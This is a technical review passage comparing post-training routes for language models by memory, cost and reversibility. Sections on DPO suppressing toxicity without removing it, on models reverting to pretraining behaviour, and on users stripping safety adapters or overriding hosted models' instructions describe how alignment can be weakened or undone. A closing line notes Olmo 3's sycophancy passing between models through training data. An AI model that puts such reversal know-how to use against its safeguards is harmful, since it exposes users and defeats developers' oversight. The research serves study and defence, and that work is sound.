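In ordinary SFT, unlikely tokens dominate the loss because each contributes so much to it. Many of these tokens reflect one author's choice of words, and learning them would pull the model away from its own style. GIFT weights each token by the probability the instruct model gives it, so a token at 90% counts 45 times as much as one at 2%. On the mathematics data, low-confidence tokens made up 80% of the loss with Shadow-FT and 30% with GIFT. Computing the weights for 2,000 examples took about two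 minutes.

Ruan and colleagues trained on 2,000 mathematics solutions or 10,000 medical questions. The figures are average accuracies over several tests.

| Model and task | Untouched | Trained directly | Shadow-FT | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 62.6 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 68.8 |

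Direct training roughly halved the mathematics scores after only about eight updates of 256 examples each. Ruan and colleagues note that sampling at a temperature of 1 exaggerates the damage. Shadow-FT also made Qwen2.5 worse than the untouched model at every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, while GIFT improved it slightly at every size. When the base model supplied the token weights, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0, so the benefit depends on taking the weights from the instruct model. Neither method lowered IFEval scores by more than 0.2 points.

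Both methods are meant to preserve the instruct model's behaviour, but none of these benchmarks tests refusals. The methods may preserve refusals better than fine-tuning the instruct model directly, because the base model has few refusals to unlearn and so its training is less likely to weaken them. The Chat Vector experiment provides indirect evidence for this. Adding the chat difference after the Chinese training led to fewer than half as many unsafe answers as giving Llama 2 Chat the same training directly, though the two models did about equally badly under role play.

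Researchers have nonetheless used the method for other purposes. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) compares it with direct training as a way to teach an instruct model the language of Portuguese oil-well reports. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses it to change an instruct model's beliefs, by training a base model on invented documents and adding the update to the instruct model. Anyone who relies on the method to preserve refusals should test the combined model on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them.

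## What each route costs for one 8-billion-parameter model

The budget for each route is based on a model with 8 billion weights, about the size of Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B, and 10,000 training examples, each with a 200-token prompt and a 300-token answer. Labour is assumed to cost $30 an hour. The example lengths and the wage are round numbers, and the results scale in proportion to them.

### Memory

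At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 16 GB. Full training needs much more memory because the usual optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. A common set-up uses two bytes for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight and four for each average, for a total of 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB.

A rank-16 adapter on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 42 million weights. Training them at 16 bytes each adds 0.7 GB to the 16 GB taken up by the frozen model. As a rough rule, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* recommends at least as many adapter weights as there are answer tokens in the training data. With 10,000 examples containing 3 million answer tokens, this adapter is more than large enough.

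| Route | Full training | Rank-16 LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (no training) | 16 GB | – |
| SFT | 128 GB | 17 GB |
| DPO, reference probabilities computed in advance | 128 GB | 17 GB |
| DPO, reference model in memory | 144 GB | 17 GB |
| PPO with four separate models | 288 GB | 65 GB |
| PPO with one shared base | – | 17 GB |

DPO with LoRA needs only one copy of the model, because switching off the adapter restores the starting model, which serves as the reference. PPO with full fine-tuning needs 128 GB each for the policy and value models, which are trained, and 16 GB each for the reward and reference models, which are frozen. PPO with LoRA needs 64 GB for four separate copies of the model, plus memory for training two small adapters. If the developer also trained the reward model as an adapter on the same base, all four models can share one frozen copy of that base.

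These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that training stores for the backward pass. Activations grow with the batch size and the length of the text, and LoRA doesn't remove them. PPO also needs memory for the answers being generated. Llama 3.1 8B stores about 0.13 MB of attention data per token, so 512 prompt-and-answer pairs of 500 tokens each take 34 GB. Four 80 GB GPUs would hold the 288 GB for full PPO but leave only 32 GB for everything else, while LoRA SFT and DPO fit on one GPU.

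*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, reports 64 GB of memory for full training of Qwen3 8B, 18 GB with a rank-64 adapter and 22 GB with a rank-128 adapter. The figure for full training is half the 128 GB above. It comes to exactly 8 bytes per weight, which would fit a set-up that stores the weights, the gradient and both averages at two bytes each and keeps no precise copy of the weights. The rank-128 adapter scored 71.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, against 73.3% for full training, a difference of about half a problem on a 30-problem test.

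### Measured training time

In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B Instruct with several methods, all using rank-16 adapters. The hours are for one A100, an older GPU with 80 GB of memory.

| Training | Data | A100 hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 7.41 |
| SFT | 10,000 answers | 1.5 | 6.71 |
| DPO | 10,000 pairs | 2.0 | 7.08 |
| REINFORCE++ | 10,000 prompts | 6.5 | 7.35 |
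| DMAPO | 1,871 selected answers | 13.8 | 7.50 |

REINFORCE++ is a reinforcement learning algorithm without a value model, and its reward model here had only 0.4 billion parameters. PPO with full-sized value and reward models would take longer. Scoring took 2.5 of the 6.5 hours, which presumably includes generating the answers, since the researchers list no separate time for that.

DPO took only a third longer than SFT. Based on the number of operations, DPO with LoRA should take about three times as long, because it processes two answers instead of one and runs the reference model on both. ORPO and SimPO took 2.0 hours, the same as DPO, even though they have no reference model. Fixed overheads such as loading the model probably account for much of the time in runs this short.

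SFT, DPO and REINFORCE++ all made the instruct model worse on MT-Bench, and ORPO left it practically unchanged at 7.42. DMAPO, the researchers' own method, scored highest, but only 0.09 points above the original instruct model. In DMAPO, the model writes four answers to each prompt, and copies of Qwen3 8B score them for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. The model is then trained with KTO on the 3.45% of answers that are clearly good or clearly bad on all three. Training took 0.6 hours, and writing and scoring the answers took the other 13.2. On Llama 3.1 8B, even DMAPO lowered the score slightly, from 7.85 to 7.80, which is another reason to test an instruct model before training it.

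Longer reinforcement learning runs take far more GPU time. Liu and colleagues put 2,000 steps of GRPO training for Qwen3 8B on competition mathematics at over 60 GPU-hours on the faster H100. PPO needed 1.2 times as many operations as GRPO.

### Olmo 3's training times

Ettinger and colleagues report how long each stage took for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s:

| Stage | Time | GPUs | GPU-hours |
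|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, four learning rates in parallel | 36 hours | 256 per run | 36,864 |
| DPO, learning-rate sweep | about 18 hours | 64 per run | 1,152 to 18,432 |
| First reinforcement learning run | about 5 days | not given | – |
| Continued reinforcement learning | 21 days | 224 | 112,896 |

The range for DPO is wide because the team doesn't say how many runs were in the sweep. The lower figure assumes 64 GPUs were in use throughout, and the upper figure assumes the whole cluster was. The DPO stage took several days because the cluster was unstable, and the same problem delayed the first reinforcement learning run by at least a day.

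The 21-day continuation alone used about twelve times as many GPU-hours as one of the four SFT runs. At the team's price of $2 per GPU-hour, it cost about $226,000, compared with $18,000 for one SFT run.

These figures can't be scaled down to check those of Yao and colleagues. Olmo's team trained all the weights of a model more than four times as large, on far more data, and the model wrote long chains of reasoning, whereas Yao and colleagues trained small adapters on ordinary instructions. The units also differ, as one study reports GPU-hours for single runs and the other reports elapsed time for whole stages, including failed experiments. In both studies, reinforcement learning took much more time than DPO.

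### What a training run costs

IntuitionLabs reports that Lambda and Runpod both listed an H100 at $3.99 an hour in October 2026, about double Olmo's assumed price. Amazon charged $5.97 for reserved capacity. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a November median of $1.60 for a group that includes both the A100 and the H100. At that rate, the runs in Yao and colleagues' study cost $2.40 for SFT, $3.20 for DPO and $10.40 for REINFORCE++.

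Developers can also pay by the token. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, trains LoRA adapters on the company's GPUs while the developer writes the training loop. In late 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* listed Qwen3 8B at $0.44 per million tokens for training, $0.195 for reading input and $0.60 for writing output. With the 10,000 examples assumed above, one run would cost:

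| Route | Trained | Read | Written | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5 million | – | – | $2.20 |
| DPO | 10 million | 10 million | – | $6.35 |
| PPO | 50 million | 68 million | 12 million | $42 |

The DPO figure is based on computing the reference probabilities at the input price. If the training program computes them itself, Tinker charges the training price, which raises the total to $8.80. The PPO figure is based on four answers per prompt, with the value model counted as a second adapter, and includes $4.40 to train a reward model on the preference pairs. A PPO run with 256,000 answers, as in InstructGPT, would cost about $250. Starting from a base model adds the price of SFT to both DPO and PPO.

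Other services have similar rates. Morph's *Together AI Pricing* lists July 2026 rates of $0.48 to $1.35 per million training tokens for models of up to 16 billion parameters, depending on the method. Together AI charges at least $4 for most jobs. OpenAI charges by the token for supervised and preference tuning, but its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour of training for o4-mini.

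The simplest services, which need only an uploaded dataset, are becoming harder to find. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before. Active customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, according to an email quoted in a post on its developer forum, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Fireworks AI no longer accepts new jobs for managed SFT and DPO, though it still sells training to developers who write their own training loop. Developers who can't write one will need to hire someone, at a cost well above any price in the table.

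### When an adapter becomes cheaper than a prefix

URIAL's 1,011-token prefix costs nothing to train but adds about a billion input tokens over a million calls. At Tinker's price for Qwen3 8B, those tokens cost $197. A million ordinary calls, each with 200 tokens in and 300 out, cost $219, so the prefix nearly doubles the bill.

Prompt caching makes the prefix much cheaper. The service stores its calculations for text it has already processed and charges less when a later prompt starts with the same text. Tinker's cached price is $0.039 per million tokens, which cuts the cost of the prefix to $39 per million calls. At Fireworks AI, the discount ranges from 50% by default to 98% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An application with little traffic may save less, because a service doesn't store every prefix indefinitely.

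An adapter pays for itself after

$$\text{calls} = \frac{C}{1{,}011 \times p}$$

where C is the extra one-off cost of the adapter and p is the price of one input token. The calculation assumes that calls to the adapted model cost the same as calls to the original.

| Extra cost of the adapter | Calls to break even, no caching | Calls to break even, with caching |
|---|---|---|
| One SFT run on existing data ($2.20) | 11,000 | 56,000 |
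| Four SFT runs with different learning rates ($8.80) | 45,000 | 223,000 |
| Four runs on 1,000 newly written examples ($7,501) | 38 million | 190 million |

The last row assumes each example takes 15 minutes to write. It leaves out testing because the prefix needs testing too. The break-even point therefore depends far more on whether the developer already has suitable examples than on the price of training.

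URIAL is meant for base models, but Qwen3 8B is already an instruct model. The nearest base model on Tinker's list, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, costs $0.30 per million tokens for input and $1.463 for training. At those prices, one SFT run breaks even after about 24,000 calls without caching and 121,000 with it. An instruct model may need only a 100-token system prompt, which would cost about $20 per million calls without caching, so an adapter would need ten times as many calls to pay for itself.

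Hosting can cost more than everything above, because an adapted model may need its own GPU. Fireworks AI charges $8 an hour for a dedicated H100, or $192 a day. The same money would pay for about 460,000 calls a day to a shared model with the uncached prefix, or 740,000 with the cached one. Below that volume, the prefix is cheaper even if the adapter itself costs nothing. These figures use Tinker's prices as a stand-in for those of a service that runs an 8-billion-parameter model for many customers at once, since Tinker's production service covers only a few of the company's own models. A developer who has to rent a GPU either way can ignore the hosting price. This may well be the case for base models, which few shared services offer.

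### Data and labour

Writing 10,000 demonstrations at 15 minutes each would cost $75,000, over 30,000 times the price of one SFT run on them. Comparing two answers is quicker than writing one, so 10,000 human preferences at three minutes per pair would cost $15,000. URIAL needs only three good examples, which a careful writer could produce and test in a day or two.

AI labels are far cheaper than human ones. Yao and colleagues spent 13.2 A100-hours, or about $21 at $1.60 an hour, writing and scoring 54,236 answers. They kept only 1,871, so each usable answer cost about a cent. Paying people to spend a minute on each of the 54,236 answers would cost about $27,000. Replacing the Qwen3 8B judges with the much larger Llama 3.1 70B didn't improve the MT-Bench score, which was 7.45 instead of 7.50. Larger collections with commercial judges cost more. For example, the GPT-4o judgements for Tülu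 3 cost roughly $10,000. Delta learning doesn't need a judge.

The saving brings a risk that the trained model picks up its judges' biases and the habits of the models that wrote the answers. The DMAPO data are also specific to one model. A developer can reuse them with DPO or SimPO for that model, but has to write and score new answers for a different one.

PPO gets more use out of each human label than on-policy DPO with human judges. Once a reward model has been trained on 10,000 comparisons, it can score any number of new answers for only the cost of running it on them. On-policy DPO without a reward model would need another $15,000 of human comparisons for every 10,000 new pairs.

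### Tuning and evaluation

One run is rarely enough. Testing six values of β with four learning rates for DPO, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did, would take 24 runs and cost about $108 on Tinker, with all the runs sharing one set of reference probabilities. Twenty-four PPO runs would cost about $920. The tenfold rule for LoRA's learning rate narrows the search, and Thinking Machines Lab says the best rate doesn't depend on the adapter's rank.

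Each run also produces a model that needs testing. After Olmo 3's SFT runs, the team spent about 12 hours on evaluation, merging and confirming the checkpoint, a third of the time the training took. For an 8-billion-parameter model, generating answers to XSTest's 450 prompts costs about ten cents. Having a person read them at one minute each takes 7.5 hours and costs $225, more than all 24 DPO runs combined. A sensible compromise is to have a judge model screen every candidate and have people read answers only from the best few.

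### Weight addition

Copying post-training needs no GPU. A program reads three sets of weights, 48 GB in all, and writes a fourth. It can do this one matrix at a time, so an ordinary computer has enough memory. The developer still has to choose the strength λ and test the result. Paying people to read the XSTest answers at five strengths would cost $1,125, and if the model works in another language, they must be fluent in that language.

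If the target model doesn't yet exist, training it costs much more than the addition. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter base model at 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, training on the 48 billion tokens used for the Estonian model would take about 1,700 GPU-hours, or $6,900 at $3.99 an hour. The 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese text used for Chat Vector would take about 110 GPU-hours, or under $450, although that model was larger and would have trained more slowly.

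## How far each route can be undone

"Reversible" can mean that a developer can restore the old model exactly, turn a change up or down, or withdraw it from people who already have it. A route can be much easier to reverse in one sense than in another. For example, a developer who has published a fully fine-tuned model can restore the old one on their own computer in minutes, but can't withdraw copies of the new one that other people already have.

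### Restoring the original model

The table gives the steps for a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each.

| Route | How to restore the original | What the developer must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Delete it | Nothing extra |
| Separate LoRA adapter | Detach it | Nothing extra |
| Merged LoRA adapter | Load the original weights, or subtract the adapter | 16 GB, or about 0.08 GB for a rank-16 adapter |
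| Full fine-tuning with SFT, DPO or PPO | Load a saved checkpoint | 16 GB |
| Added weight difference | Load the original weights, or subtract the difference | 16 GB |

SFT, DPO and PPO share a row because how easily an update can be undone depends on whether it is stored in a separate file or has overwritten the old weights, not on the training objective. An adapter trained with PPO can be removed as cleanly as one trained with SFT.

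*On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) draws the same distinction from tests on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Removing a separate module restored the original behaviour to within numerical precision. Models with overwritten weights never recovered, because the test ruled out keeping a copy of the original weights. Developers who use DPO or PPO normally have such a copy, because the frozen reference model is the starting model.

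Loading an earlier checkpoint to undo one round of training also discards all later training. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests in March and teaches it about a product in June. Going back to February's checkpoint removes both changes. Subtracting only the weight changes from March keeps those from June, but the June training started from the March model and may depend on it, so the developer has to test the result.

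### What merging does to an adapter

Developers often merge an adapter into the weights so that they can distribute a single ordinary model. *LoRA* (2021), the original paper on the method, describes switching tasks by subtracting one adapter's product BA from the weights and adding another's. In exact arithmetic, the subtraction restores the original model. But computers round the weights, usually to a two-byte format called BF16 that keeps only two or three significant digits, so the restored weights may not match the originals exactly.

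Merging a LoRA adapter into BF16 weights and then subtracting it restores most of the original weights. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If the adapter adds 0.00004 to a weight of that size, the sum rounds back to the old value. If it adds 0.00008, the sum rounds up to the next number. Subtracting 0.00008 then gives a value about a third of the gap above the original, which rounds back to it. The exceptions are mainly small weights that the adapter makes much larger, because larger numbers have wider gaps between them and rounding the sum loses detail from the original weight.

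Rounding does more damage to the adapted model. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), merging an adapter into a BF16 model lost about two thirds of the size of the update. In a version of the model that stored weights in four and eight bits, the loss was 93%, and no stored value changed in one group of four-bit layers. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) reports that a simple merge into a four-bit model gave 75.6% accuracy, only slightly above the 74.0% without the adapter. The typical weight change was at least 45 times too small to alter the stored value, so merging accidentally and largely undid the training.

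Even in BF16, a merged model can behave differently from the one the developer tested. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared 51 fine-tuned models before and after merging. To pass, a model's two versions had to give the same answer to at least 99% of 3,406 prompts and differ little on three main results. Only three models passed, although agreement was at least 92% for all 51. A developer should therefore test the merged model and keep the adapter and the original weights.

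### Turning a change up or down

A developer who adds a weight difference to a model can scale that difference by a multiplier λ, from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the trained version) or beyond. The same multiplier works on a LoRA adapter.

In *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum*, Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested λ as a control for preference training. They used Claude 3 Sonnet to write about 38,000 medical, financial and legal questions. Each question had an expert answer, a generic answer, and a refusal that recommended a professional. For each field, they trained Mistral 7B Instruct to prefer expert answers to generic ones and generic answers to refusals, using DPO with the IPO loss. They call the resulting change in weights an "alignment vector".

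The team measured which of the three written answers the model considered most probable. GPT-4 also classified answers that the model wrote itself, apparently only 20 at each setting. These are the medical results:

| λ | Most probable: expert | Generic | Declines | Written by model: expert | Generic | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 (original) | 75% | 25% | 0% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
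| −0.7 | 26% | 44% | 30% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| −1.2 | 3% | 13% | 84% | 5% | 20% | 75% |

The original model already gave mostly expert answers, so a positive λ had little effect. Most of the control comes from negative values, which push the original model in the direction opposite to training. At λ = −1.2, the model declined most medical questions, although training had only favoured expert answers. When prompted to decline, the original model did so in only 30% of its answers.

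Strong settings had side effects. With the medical difference at −1.2, declining also became the most probable response to 77% of financial questions and 74% of legal ones, up from none. In a general test, the model preferred the more helpful answer in 49% of cases, down from 60%. Shahriar and colleagues report no regression in safety, but in their own figures the model's preference for safe answers fell from 58% to 49% with the legal difference at −1.4.

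This spill-over makes it hard to control each field separately. Adding all three differences at various strengths produced 22 of the 27 possible combinations of behaviour. A behaviour counted as achieved if it was the most common of the three, so in one combination declining counted at 46% in medicine and 42% in finance. Training directly for that combination gave at least 98% in every field. The paper estimates that searching for settings was twelve times faster than 27 separate training runs, taking 155 hours instead of 1,944. Including the three 72-hour runs that produced the differences, it was about five times faster.

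The method also worked for safety. Raising λ from 0 to 1 on a difference from safety training increased the model's preference for safe answers from 53% to 93%. When the team added the medical difference to a safety-trained model, moving λ between −1 and 1 changed the preference for expert medical answers by 81 points but the safety score by only 11.

### Subtracting behaviour learned in pretraining

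Subtraction can also weaken behaviour that a model learned in pretraining. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting weight difference from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, compared with 1.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

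They did the same with an image model and eight recognition tasks. Average accuracy on the subtracted tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a separate control task fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random change of the same size lowered the control score just as much but barely affected the eight tasks, so the subtraction was well targeted. These edits created new models rather than restoring old ones, so a developer would have to test them as new models.

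### Adjusting the output instead of the weights

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, apply λ to a model's predictions. This gives λ a precise meaning in terms of the RLHF objective:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The ratio of the best policy to the reference model is proportional to exp(r/β), so raising that ratio to the power λ has the same effect as dividing β by λ. In the earlier example of a long list and a short paragraph, setting λ to 2 is the same as halving β, and raises the paragraph's share from 64% to 83%. A real system mixes the two models' scores one token at a time, which only approximates the formula.

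To avoid running two complete models, Zhu and colleagues added a trainable copy of the model's bottom layer and froze everything else. The program runs the text with and without the extra layer, then mixes the two predictions. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B after DPO on UltraFeedback:

| λ | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT model) | 8.3% | 7.43 | 7.01 |
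| 0.5 | 30.5% | 8.17 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 45.1% | 8.21 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 50.8% | 8.48 | 5.94 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 8.51 | 5.58 |

At λ = 1.5 the model beat ordinary full DPO on Arena-Hard (45.5%), but its second-turn answers had become much worse. Zhu and colleagues blame the DPO data, which contain only single exchanges. This can't be the whole explanation, because a mix of the SFT model and a full DPO model trained on the same data scored 8.28 on the second turn at λ = 2. The extra layer probably contributed. Running both paths also doubles the memory needed for stored attention data and slows the model down.

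### Does DPO remove a behaviour or cover it up?

Turning a change down to zero restores the old behaviour but doesn't show what happened to that behaviour inside the trained model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for it in GPT-2 Medium. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden state, in proportion to how strongly the neuron activates. They found neurons whose vectors make insults and swear words more likely. They then ran DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences, which lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

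The weights had barely changed, and the vectors for toxic words were still there. The neurons that activate those vectors fired less because many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the hidden state away from the region that triggers them. Lee and colleagues conclude that abilities from pretraining are "not removed, but rather bypassed". They also brought toxicity back to its original level without retraining.

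Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) revised part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They tested GPT-2 Medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In the models that had not yet been through DPO, they set the most toxic neurons' activations to their average levels after DPO. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons, just over half of which reduced toxicity while the others increased it.

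Yang and colleagues also found that the neurons' vectors had hardly changed, so both studies support the view that DPO suppresses toxic behaviour without removing its source. Small weight changes alone would be weak evidence, since the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B also have very similar weights but behave differently. The stronger evidence is that the original vectors remain and still promote toxic words when activated. Complete removal might not even be desirable, because a model has to represent insults in some form to recognise them. These studies used base models continuing text, and refusals in a chat model may work differently.

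### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

If the old behaviour is still there, further training might bring it back. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models have "elasticity", a tendency to return to what they learned in pretraining. The paper treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. Its theory predicts that when a model is trained on new data, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, the fit to the alignment data would worsen 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

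In one test, Ji and colleagues saved checkpoints during SFT and trained each on answers from another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny. They take this as evidence that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it forward. But the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and the earlier checkpoints may have written more predictable ones.

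In their other, more direct test, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe conversation, then on fewer examples of the opposite behaviour. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour started with better scores but lost them faster. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples and attributes most of the reversion to those that differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted.

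Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation. In their theory, the resistance to SFT depends on how narrow the model's answers are. In its simplest form,

$$\text{rebound} = -p\,C_{+} + (1-p)\,C_{-}$$

Here p is the probability of a desirable answer. C₊ is the sum of the squared next-token probabilities among desirable answers, and C₋ is the same for undesirable ones. If every refusal begins with the same token, C₊ is 1 at that position, and if there are ten equally likely first tokens, it is 0.1. When C₊ and C₋ are both 0.5, a model that behaves well 90% of the time has a rebound of −0.4, which pulls it towards worse behaviour, while one that behaves well 10% of the time has a rebound of +0.4. Bad behaviour is therefore as unstable as good behaviour, and in the experiments a few steps of training on harmless data largely removed it.

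As predicted, models that learned safety from fixed refusal templates lost it faster than those trained on varied answers. Kim and Kim had found that fixed refusal phrases also increase over-refusal, which is a second reason to avoid them. The difference remained when the later training used Alpaca, a dataset Huang and colleagues treat as unrelated to safety. But Qi and colleagues had found that training on Alpaca weakens refusals, so this isn't a neutral test.

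Huang and colleagues also found that training a behaviour away does not undo it as fully as restoring a checkpoint. They trained models on a behaviour, reversed it until the scores were back near the original level, then taught it again. The longer the initial training had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. A developer who discovers an unwanted behaviour should therefore return to a checkpoint from before it appeared, if possible, instead of relying on corrective training.

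Neither team tested whether models drift back after DPO, and Huang and colleagues leave that to future work. The experiments also don't show that a model drifts by itself, since its weights stay fixed until someone changes them.

### Who can undo the change

If the owner can easily remove a change, so can anyone else who has the weights. If a developer publishes a base model with a separate safety adapter, users can leave the adapter off. Merging the adapter into the model removes that option, but the original base model may still be available elsewhere. Replacing a published model with a safer version doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. Ji and colleagues point out that open release helps outsiders find and fix weaknesses, but warn that misuse would become much easier if methods for reversing alignment improved.

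The provider of a hosted model controls both the change and its removal. It can withdraw a faulty version from every user at once. Users can't delete the system prompt or detach the adapters, although they can try to override the model's instructions with their own prompts. The provider can also retire a version that a customer depends on, so a customer who may need to restore exactly the same model years later is safer with downloaded weights.

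Even a hosted provider can't withdraw the answers its model has already generated. Other developers may have trained their own models on those answers, and Olmo 3's sycophancy showed that a behavior can pass from one model to another through training data even when nobody can see it there.
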